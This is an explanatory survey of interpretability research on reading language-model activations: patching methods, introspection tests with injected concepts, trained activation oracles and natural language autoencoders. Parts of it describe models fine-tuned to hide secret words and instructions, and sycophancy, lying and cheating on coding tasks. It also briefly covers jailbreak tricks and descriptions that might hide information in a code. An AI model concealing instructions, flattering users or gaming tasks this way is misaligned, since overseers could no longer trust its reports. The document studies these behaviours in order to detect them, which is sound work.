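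The best evidence for a shared mechanism involves a small group of attention heads that copy J-space content between positions. In one experiment, the researchers added a J-lens vector to the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model reported the concept 54% of the time, but 9% of the time after they switched off these heads, which make up about 1% of the heads in the middle layers. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce the rate. Butlin and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive, because the heads were selected by their average scores and might each carry only part of the J-space.

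These findings don't settle whether Claude has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position, and their evidence is only about whether information is available for Claude to report and reason with. Dehaene and Naccache think that fully explaining this availability would leave little else to explain about experience. Butlin and colleagues treat the findings as a modest reason to think experience is more likely, but they remain highly uncertain, partly because experience may require a living body or some other feature that language models lack.

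## How can a model be made to describe its own activations without training?

Researchers can copy an activation from one prompt into a second prompt that asks for a description, then let the model keep writing. This method can produce whole names and sentences, while a lens gives a list of tokens. The text is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the layers after the one where the activation was inserted. Small changes to the layer, the prompt or the length of the activation vector can also change the description completely.

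### Patching an activation into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues call their version of the method Patchscopes. It has four steps:

1. Run a model on a source prompt and save one activation.
2. Transform the activation if necessary, for example with a matrix fitted to convert between layers.
3. Run a model on a target prompt that contains a placeholder such as "x", and replace the placeholder's activation at a chosen layer with the saved one.
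4. Run the remaining layers and let the model continue the text.

For the champagne prompt, the saved activation could be $h_9^{20}$, at the token "is". The target prompt could be "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor, x". If the activation mainly represents France, the model might continue with ": Country in Western Europe".

Four settings define the source: a prompt $S$, a position $i$, a model $M$ and a layer $\ell$. Five define the target: a prompt $T$, a position $i^*$, a transformation $f$, a model $M^*$ and a layer $\ell^*$. With a bar to mark activations in the target run, the patch is

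$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell)$$

Several older methods, including the logit lens and the tuned lens, are special cases. In both of these, the target layer is the last one, so only the unembedding follows and the target prompt makes no difference. The function $f$ leaves the activation unchanged in the logit lens and is a fitted map in the tuned lens.

Causal tracing finds which activations a model needs to recall a fact, and it uses the same prompt twice. In the target run, the researcher adds random noise to the input vectors so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then checks whether restoring one activation from the noise-free run brings the answer back. Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced the prompts in the last three rows of the table.

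| Method | Target prompt | Transformation | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Any | None | Last |
| Tuned lens | Any | Fitted matrix and vector | Last |
| Causal tracing | Source prompt plus noise | None | Same as source |
| Token identity | Random tokens, each repeated after an arrow | None | Same as source |
| Entity description | Names with short descriptions, then "x" | None | Same as source |
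| Attribute extraction | A phrase such as "The largest city in x" | None | Any |

### From "Great" to Alexander the Great

Researchers can use the entity-description prompt to follow how a model identifies the person a name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on "Alexander the Great" and took the activation at the last token, "Great", after each early layer.

When the researchers patched in the layer 1 activation at "Great" in "Alexander the Great", the model wrote "Britain: Country in the European Union", turning "Great" into "Great Britain". Activations from layers 2 to 4 produced text about Wall Street and the crash of 1929, which the researchers link to "the Great Depression". With the layer 5 activation, the model described an ancient Greek ruler. The activation at "Great" seems to have picked up information from "the" first and from "Alexander" a few layers later.

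At layer 1, the activation may have held little beyond the word "Great", which the model then completed in the second prompt, so the mention of Britain doesn't mean that the model considered Britain before settling on Alexander. The completion also varies by model. Given the layer 1 activation for "Will Smith", Vicuna 13B described the Smithsonian museums and Pythia 12B described the gun maker Smith & Wesson.

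The researchers also tested 200 well-known and 200 obscure names. Vicuna's descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, then slowly less similar. The decline may come from the placeholder, the letter "x". If the patch goes in at layer 7, the target run's earlier layers still represent "x", and later tokens can attend to them. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna described the socialite at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept".

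### What the 2024 experiments showed

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the token-identity prompt on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters to test how early an activation contains enough information to produce the model's next token. The prompt has the form "tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂; …; tokₖ", and the activation being tested replaces the one at the last token. From layer 10 onwards, this method predicted the model's original next token better than the logit lens and a regression-based tuned lens did, by up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. All three methods did poorly before layer 10.

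The Patchscope has an advantage here because it runs the remaining layers, which the lenses skip. Those layers can't get any more information from the source prompt, so a correct prediction shows that the activation was enough for them to produce the word. But the model may not yet have computed that word at the layer where the researchers read the activation.

A second experiment extracted facts about a subject from the activation at its last token. To find the largest city in the United States, the method takes the activation at "States" and patches it in at the x in "The largest city in x". On GPT-J 6B, this was significantly more accurate than a trained linear probe on six of twelve tasks, significantly less accurate on one, and about as accurate on the other five. When the task was to name a company's chief executive, the method scored 48% and the probe 5%.

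That gap overstates the Patchscope's advantage. A probe can only output labels from its training examples, and most companies have different chief executives, so the probe had little chance of naming the right one for a company it had not seen. The Patchscope also got one attempt per target layer, and was counted as correct if any attempt named the answer within 20 tokens. A correct answer also doesn't show that the activation contained the fact, because if the activation only identified the United States, the later layers could have supplied New York. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that the fact can be extracted from the activation with the model's own computation.

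Patching can also correct some reasoning errors. Vicuna 13B could separately name the company that created Visual Basic Script and the chief executive of Microsoft, but it could fail when a question combined the two steps. The researchers ran "the company that created Visual Basic Script" by itself, took the activation at its last token, and patched it into the last token of "The current CEO of". The model could then look up the chief executive as if the prompt had named Microsoft.

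The researchers tested 46 two-step questions for which the model could do each step separately. With patching, the model answered 50% correctly, compared with 19.57% for plain generation and 35.71% for a prompt that began "Let's think step by step." This shows that patching can work, but the comparison favored it. The researchers knew where to split each question, and they counted a success if any pair of source and target layers worked. They also cut the step-by-step answers off after 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. *Auto-Patching* (2025) describes a way to choose what to patch automatically, without splitting the question by hand.

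This repair worked best with target layers 6 to 16. Patching into later layers probably fails because the model has already processed "The current CEO of" by then and can no longer use the company's name.

### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed a similar method, *SelfIE*, at about the same time. They treat the activation as a message and ask the model to repeat or summarise it. A simple prompt is a placeholder for the activation followed by "Please repeat the previous message". In most of their experiments on Llama-2 70B Chat, they filled five placeholders with the same activation and started the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".

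Patchscopes is a general framework that often prompts the model for one attribute, while SelfIE prompts it for an open-ended summary. SelfIE also inserts the activation at layer 3 regardless of which layer it came from, assuming that layers represent information in similar ways. Because the insertion is so early, later tokens can attend to the original placeholder only in the first few layers.

A model asked for a summary may keep writing after it has used up what the activation contains. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have represented only Mount Everest. Chen and colleagues therefore give each word $t_k$ a relevancy score:

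$$r_k = P(t_k \mid I, t_{<k}, h) - P(t_k \mid I, t_{<k})$$

Here $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $t_{<k}$ is the text written so far and $h$ is the inserted activation. The score is high if inserting the activation makes the word much more likely. After "Mount Everest", the words "tourist attraction" might be about as likely without the activation, and so score low. But a high score doesn't rule out that later layers added the information. If the activation represents France and the prompt is a question about a country's capital, "Paris" will score highly even if the later layers supplied it.

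To check whether the descriptions are accurate, Chen and colleagues used short texts from a simulated game world that describe a series of actions and the states of objects. They took the activation at an object's last mention and asked the model to choose between two possible states. It chose correctly in roughly 60 to 80% of cases, about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples, and did better with activations from later layers.

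They also used SelfIE to decide how to edit the model. In one test, they prompted the model to value humans above aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then changed layer 6 to turn an activation whose SelfIE description was about this ranking into one whose description was about equality. Afterwards, the model treated the two species equally in 96 scenarios, compared with 1 scenario after an edit that used randomly chosen activations. This is evidence that the descriptions identified something the model uses, at least for this topic.

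SelfIE's longer explanations have less support. One suggests that a string of exclamation marks gets past the model's safety training by conveying urgency. Neither the two-option test nor the edit checks a causal claim like this.

### Choosing the layer, prompt and scale

A description may be poor because the settings are wrong, even when the activation contains the information. In the game-world test, SelfIE generally worked better when Chen and colleagues inserted the activation before layer 20. Smaller models did worse, largely because they didn't follow the instructions. Llama-2 7B failed to choose either option in 27% of its answers, compared with 4% for the 70B model. When they did choose an option, all the models had similar accuracy.

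The scale (length) of the inserted vector can matter even more. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, inserted feature directions from a sparse autoencoder into the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" Gemma 2B gave contradictory definitions when the scale was too low, and definitions generic enough to fit almost any word when it was too high.

To find a good scale for the inserted direction, the researchers measured how similar the layer 16 activation at the end of the prompt was to that direction, and how certain the model was about the first word of its answer. Neither measure was reliable alone, but combining them often ranked a good scale in the top three. The method still worked poorly for features that represent spelling. For a feature active on words that start with "Char", the model sometimes gave definitions suited to "charity"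 or "charming".

Scale may also explain why Patchscopes rarely works on the output of a single MLP. In one example from *Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025), patching an MLP's output at the token "Wales" produced "Tesla, Car Company". When they scaled up the vector, the description became "Royalty Title of a Woman", which made sense because the activation after that layer was decoded as a British princess. They suggest that the meaningful features had been too weak for the model to pick up. But trying several scales and keeping the most sensible description can make the method look more reliable than it is, so researchers need to choose the scale without knowing the expected answer.

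*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) shows how convincing wrong descriptions can be. For a feature that represents event-handling code, Llama 3.3 70B wrote fluently about a small hill at one scale, an alarm at another and a formal meeting at a third.

Their solution leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small adapter that transforms the vector before insertion. The simplest version has one number $\alpha$ for the scale and one vector $b$:

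$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

The researchers trained adapters on vectors with known descriptions, then tested them on vectors for topics from Wikipedia. With a larger adapter that replaces $\alpha$ with a full matrix, Llama 3.1 8B's best description matched the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 1% without an adapter. In tests on autoencoder features, the vector $b$ accounted for about 85% of the improvement in loss on held-out examples. By itself, $b$ produces generic descriptions in the style of the training examples, so it seems to determine the kind of answer the model gives, while the inserted vector supplies the content.

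These results suggest that the model can often describe a vector when it is in a familiar form. Barez and colleagues similarly note that a vector inserted by Patchscopes can push the model's activations outside their normal range. Other researchers train the describing model, which can improve the descriptions but makes it less clear where their content comes from.

### Looking for intermediate answers

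Researchers have used these methods to look for steps that a model doesn't write down. Pepper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. The answer is Athens, and the unstated step is Plato. They generated ten descriptions at every layer and token for 500 questions that the model answered correctly. At least one description named the unstated step for 56% of the questions without an adapter and for 91% with one. Linear probes identified the step for 86%.

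The 56% figure greatly overstates how useful the untrained method is. Even on questions where both versions succeeded, only 0.38% of its descriptions named the missing step, compared with 4.26% with the adapter. Someone who didn't already know to look for Plato would have trouble finding the name among thousands of descriptions. A description of *The Republic* would also naturally mention Plato whether or not the model had used Plato to reach Athens, so a separate test is needed to tell whether descriptions reveal more than the input text.

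Patchscopes can also mislead about the order of steps. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied it to questions with two to four steps. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became decodable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became decodable at the subject of the question, at layer 5.6. They did not find this reversal on two-step questions.

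Liu and colleagues suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once and that later attention layers select the relevant one. Their interventions indicate that this early recall can influence the answer, especially in weaker models. But Patchscopes output from early layers is noisy and can match the right name by chance. The four-step reversal in Llama remained after the researchers filtered out suspicious text. Still, the order in which answers become decodable is weak evidence of the order in which the model works them out.

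In other studies, the target prompt asks for the solution to a problem instead of a description. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the model first solves a problem step by step while the researchers save its activations. They then ask for the answer alone and replace the activation at the last token of the prompt with a saved one from the same layer. Because the model always picks its most likely token, any change in its answer must come from the patch. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), such patches moved the model away from its original answer most strongly in the middle to late layers. Patching of this kind tests whether an activation is enough to change or correct an answer, without relying on the model to describe the activation accurately.

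### Can a model notice an inserted concept?

Patchscopes and SelfIE prompt the model to explain an activation as if it were a word or message. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether a model could notice a concept added to its activations and name it. To build a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the vector at one layer while a prompt explained that researchers could inject thoughts into the model's activations and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

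A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. This order matters because a model that has just written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injecting the same vectors didn't make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions it normally answered "no" to.

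In one failed trial with the vector for "ocean," the model denied having any injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected the text, but the model did not report it.

Later studies suggest that noticing an injection and naming the concept are separate abilities. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 32% and 13%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. If its answers had been based on the vector's content, the wrong ones should have been related to the injected concept.

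Even when a model names the injected concept correctly, ordinary steering may be the cause. Adding a "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model may write it as soon as the question requires a noun. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the vector before Qwen began to answer, and it named the right concept much less often. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found similar results for the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B, which reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, compared with 8.7% under ordinary steering. A model's report is therefore better evidence that something has disturbed its activations than of what the disturbance represents.

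In small models, even reports of an injection may be weak evidence that the model detected it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds that injections make such models more likely to say "yes" to any question, including whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias toward "yes" in the larger Qwen, but it gave some false answers to questions more similar to the one about injected thoughts. In 29% of trials with one strong injection, it reported feeling as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

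*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the detection of injected concepts in Gemma 3 27B to MLPs at about 70% depth, while naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. Before it was trained as a chat assistant, the model reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The trained model made no false reports but detected only 10.8% of injections at one strength. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports to 7.3%. The low detection rate seems to come partly from a trained reluctance to claim internal states.

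## What does training a model to answer questions about activations add?

Training lets a verbalizer answer specific questions about an activation, including many that an untrained copy of the model gets wrong. Trained verbalizers have recovered secret words and hidden instructions from models that researchers had trained to conceal them. But they also invent details, and on some tasks a simple probe or a model that reads only the text does as well or better.

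This kind of training needs correct answers, and nobody has a collection of activations with accurate descriptions. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) create one by controlling the prompt. They give the target model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by an ordinary user message. Another language model writes questions and answers about how the assistant will behave, such as what tone it will use. The researchers pair these questions and answers with the target model's activations at layer 15, which gives them a dataset of 16,732 examples.

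The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. It receives the saved activations $h$ at its first layer, together with a question $q$, and learns to write the answer $y$ by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log p_\phi\big(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, q,\, h\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the verbalizer's weights. The target model itself doesn't change. Pan and colleagues call the procedure latent interpretation tuning.

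If the verbalizer always received the activations at the instruction's tokens, it could learn to recover the instruction's words from them. Some training examples therefore include only the activations from the user's message, so the verbalizer has to learn to use the information about the instruction that attention has carried to those later tokens.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a verbalizer on about a million examples from three tasks. They wanted it to handle questions unlike those in its training.

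| Task | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions | 64,000 | Answer questions about the assistant's instructions, using the LatentQA data |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example whether a review is positive or a statement is true |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Write the tokens that came just before or just after the activations |

Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. In classification, an oracle that receives activations from a whole review can reconstruct the words and classify those, a shortcut known as text inversion. To make this harder, the researchers supplied only one activation in two-thirds of the classification examples.

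A question to the oracle names the layer, then has one placeholder token per activation, then asks something like "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the method adds each saved activation $v_i$ to the activation $h_i$ at its placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The added vector always has the same length as the activation already there, so nobody has to search for a good scale by hand, which was a weakness of the untrained methods. However, the oracle gets no information about the length of the original activation. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's activation instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, the placeholder activations grew about 100,000-fold during training.

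The training activations came from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, and most tests used 50%. In classification tests, the oracles also worked at 33% and 66% depth, which were not used in training, but they did much worse at 0% and 10%. Training takes little compute because it changes only a small set of added weights. For Qwen3-8B, it took about 10 hours on one H100 chip.

### Finding what a model hides

The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. In one, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to give hints about a word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers demanded the word, and the model gave a harmless reply. The oracle then answered a question about the model's activations while it processed the demand. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model, which is based on the logit lens.

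In another test, Llama 3.3 70B received an extra instruction in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. The model had learned to follow the instruction without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. It also did better than earlier internal methods at identifying the gender a model assumed its user to be.

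These results are impressive because the oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, not the fine-tuned ones. But methods that use only text, such as having the model continue a prompt that begins "The secret is", remained competitive. The best text-only method beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

A fourth test concerned models fine-tuned on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The researchers asked the original and the fine-tuned model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and gave the oracle the difference between their activations. An auditing agent then used the oracle's descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, the same score it got with an earlier method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the topic but missed that the advice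 was harmful. A higher score may have been hard to reach, since only one of the six models misbehaved noticeably outside its topic.

More varied training data helped. Adding context prediction improved most scores, even though holding the total at 400,000 examples left fewer examples of question answering. The full mixture did best in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test.

An oracle's accuracy also depends on which tokens' activations it receives. An oracle trained only on system-prompt questions named the secret word 4.4% of the time when it received activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% of the time when it received activations from only the token where the assistant's reply begins. In a real audit, nobody would know the secret, so auditors could not score the two options to pick the better one.

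As with probes, a failed answer doesn't show that the information is missing. The post that accompanies *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle built from a secret-keeping model very rarely recovers that model's secret word. Fine-tuning that teaches the model not to say the word may also stop the oracle from saying it. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by building their oracles from the original model.

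### Answers that can be traced to concepts

An activation oracle gives no indication of which part of the activation its answer came from. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, limit what the answer can draw on by placing a sparse bottleneck between the activation and the verbalizer:

$$h' = W_{\mathrm{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b\big)$$

An encoder scores each token's activation against 32,768 learned concepts and passes only the 16 highest scores to the decoder. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't pick concepts to suit a particular answer. Both parts first learn to predict the next stretch of web text from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, and the decoder then trains on questions about what the model assumes about its user. On held-out questions of this kind, the 16-score bottleneck reduced accuracy only slightly compared with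 a LatentQA decoder. On harder tasks its effect varied. The decoder detected one way of tricking the model into giving dangerous instructions in 50% of cases, while every other method detected it in less than 30%. For another way of tricking the model, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success.

Researchers can check the decoder's answers against the concepts. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety, but about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. This gives the decoder's answers only limited support, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, and a legal concept could be present without causing the refusal.

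### Vague and invented answers

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles on more ordinary material, mainly Qwen3 32B reasoning through problems. A language model classified 49.4% of 77 answers as vague or generic. When asked what the model under study was uncertain about, the oracle often named the model's calculations, an answer that fits almost any maths problem.

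The oracle's more specific answers were often false. While the model was counting ways to arrange plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". On a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, it mentioned eggs laid by two hens. In the plates example, the oracle seems to have identified the kind of problem and made up the details. Karvonen and colleagues had warned that this could happen, because their training never taught the oracle to express uncertainty.

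Correct answers were also hard to interpret. In well over half of its training examples, the oracle learns to reconstruct nearby words, so it may give the right reason for a model's uncertainty only because that reason appears in the text. Jakkli and colleagues therefore designed three tests in which nearby words don't help.

- **Predicting a number.** The model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any steps. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, mostly 10 and 12, whether the right answer was −8,369 or 138.
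- **Noticing missing information.** The model worked on a problem with or without a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The oracle read activations at identical words in both cases. It gave the same verdict 53 times out of 54, and never correctly identified what was missing.
- **Detecting sycophancy.** The model changed its answer to match a user's stated preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the oracle reached 0.60 at best at telling these cases from honest ones. A probe scored 0.77, though the researchers tested it on the same examples they had trained it on.

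The results were more mixed when the oracle had to explain why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and 5% remained after the researchers removed those a language model could give from the preceding text. They then changed an earlier mistake in the reasoning but kept the words the same where the activations were read. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it only repeated a keyword from just before that point.

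An oracle can also answer from what it learned in training. Qwen3 models have learned facts about Tiananmen Square that they refuse to discuss, and oracles built from them retain those facts. When the researchers asked an oracle whether the model was hiding something, it revealed the censorship at least as readily with no activations as with real ones. Fine-tuning seems to have made the oracle less likely to refuse. The conference version of the work, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends running the oracle without activations as a standard check.

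The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. They were much better than a text-only model at predicting the tokens before a given point in the reasoning. They also detected steering before it was visible in the output. When researchers added a weak "pirate" vector, the model's text looked normal, but the oracle described thoughts of the sea and ocean. This ability to detect steering may help explain the oracles' success on secret-keeping models, since fine-tuning can also shift activations in a consistent direction.

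### Better questions and more layers

Some of these faults come from the training data. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that many LatentQA questions ask for details that can't easily be recovered from the activations. An oracle trained on them learns to guess. The questions are also about a prompt that someone else wrote, not the model's own reasoning.

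Their replacement starts from reasoning that the target model wrote. Another language model splits this reasoning into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the model is about to abandon an approach, the question might be what it will try next.

The researchers built AObench to measure progress, with tests covering vagueness, invented details, sycophancy and secret words, among other things. One test uses identical tokens after different earlier text, so an oracle that only recovers those tokens can't tell the cases apart. The researchers adjusted scores so that 0 means chance. The original training method scored 0.244, and replacing only the LatentQA questions raised this to 0.310, the largest gain from any one change.

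The choice of layer mattered less. The best single layer in Qwen3-8B was layer 22, at about 62% depth, which beat layer 18 by 0.025. Using layers 21 to 25 together improved results by about 0.05. An earlier research update, *Reading Between the Layers*, also found that oracles do better with several layers, by up to 7% with three and 11% with six on unfamiliar classification tasks. Using text written by the target model for context prediction added another 0.03, and doubling the strength of the inserted activations helped slightly.

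With all the changes combined, the score reached 0.435. The new oracle gives more specific answers and follows instructions better, but Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and say it still hallucinates often. Oracles they trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. An oracle's main advantage over a probe is therefore that it can take new questions without new labels.

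### How the scoring changes the result

An oracle can look useless because of how researchers score it. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. Its preference for "No" was weaker when the answer should have been "Yes". This shows up in the difference between the scores it gives the two words:

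$$s = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC} = P\big(s_{+} > s_{-}\big)$$

The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher $s$ than a randomly chosen negative one. If $s$ were −1 for every sycophantic answer and −3 for every honest one, the oracle would answer "No" every time and get only half of a balanced test right, but its AUC would be a perfect 1. On the real test, the AUC was 0.83.

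Bauer and colleagues conclude that the earlier near-chance results on sycophancy were largely due to poor calibration. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC, which doesn't depend on calibration, and it was no higher than 0.60. Each group wrote its own version of the test, so differences in the questions, the examples or the positions they read could also contribute to the gap.

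The number of activations can matter just as much. When asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. Qwen3-8B, reading the full text, did about as well as the oracle did when given 20 activations. The oracle was therefore worse than plain reading with one activation and better with 50.

Repeated sampling can show which answers to trust. For secret words, the researchers drew ten answers per item and kept an item only if at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of items remained. Out of 1,000 items, the filter would keep 183 of the oracle's 466 correct answers and 11 of its 534 wrong ones. Agreement helps only when the oracle's mistakes vary between samples, since an oracle that answers 10 for every sum could pass the filter and still be wrong.

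*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (2026) finds that the confidence levels that oracles report barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Making the oracle choose between fixed options instead, or measuring how consistent its answers are across repeated samples, gave well-calibrated confidence estimates on every oracle tested.

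Even with suitable scoring, a newer activation oracle detected misbehaviour less well than a more capable model that read only the transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares ways to detect sycophancy, lying, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour in Qwen3.6-27B. The oracle's average AUC was 0.796, compared with 0.828 for the transcript reader and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly.

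The best method, which scored 0.907, also trains a model to answer questions but doesn't extract activations. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to answer in a separate "observer" role within the same conversation, where it can attend to everything the assistant computed. They trained it on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's behaviour. The comparison covers one target model, and the test of cheating on coding tasks has only 40 examples.

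## Can activation descriptions be learned without labelled answers?

A model can learn to describe activations without labelled answers if a second model grades each description by trying to rebuild the activation from it. Such verbalizers usually get the topic of the text right, and they have revealed information missing from a model's output, such as that the model represented its situation as a possible test. But most of their specific claims about the text are false, and longer training doesn't fix this.

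Researchers can train activation oracles only on questions whose answers they already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder has two networks: the first compresses an input into a code, and the second rebuilds the input from that code. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the input is an activation and the code is a passage of English.

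### Training on the round trip

The two networks are a verbalizer $V$ and a reconstructor $R$, both made from copies of the target model. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text, take the activation $h$ at one token, and rescale it to length 1.
2. Insert $h$ into a fixed prompt in place of one token's input vector, and let the verbalizer write a description $z$ of four or five short snippets.
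3. Give $z$ to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from. A fitted linear map turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction, $R(z)$.
4. Update both networks to bring $R(z)$ closer to $h$.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

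To report how good the reconstructions are, the researchers compare this loss with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the mean gave an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

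The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the loss only through the words it samples. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

A verbalizer that starts as a plain copy of the target model writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as an input vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. After this training, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning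 raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The method therefore starts with written examples, but they are Claude's guesses from the text, and nobody checks them against the activations.

The researchers trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each on a single layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The method requires a lot of compute. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation, so using it on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens is impractical.

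### Why the text stays readable

The loss compares only vectors, so a description can score well without being true or even readable. For example, it could be a garbled string that the reconstructor has learned to decode, or a copy of the original text, which the reconstructor could process much as the target model did.

In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled strings while the FVE kept rising. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty during reinforcement learning discourages it from moving far from that style. The length limit also prevents the verbalizer from copying a long text in full, though its descriptions do quote parts of the input.

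Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, independently developed nearly the same method using the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and showed that descriptions can be wrong or incomplete even when the reconstruction is good. Among 1,000 activations, the reconstruction was closest to the correct one 95.7% of the time. Yet one description had Sarah giving away marbles when the text had Alice giving away apples. Linear probes beat a language model reading the descriptions on all six classification tasks. In multiplication problems with two-digit answers, a probe always recovered the answer's first digit, while the descriptions never gave the full answer correctly. The descriptions left out information that simple probes could read from the activations.

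A subtler risk is that readable descriptions carry extra information in a hidden code, through their word choice or order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to a few sentences lowered it much more, but those changes also remove content.

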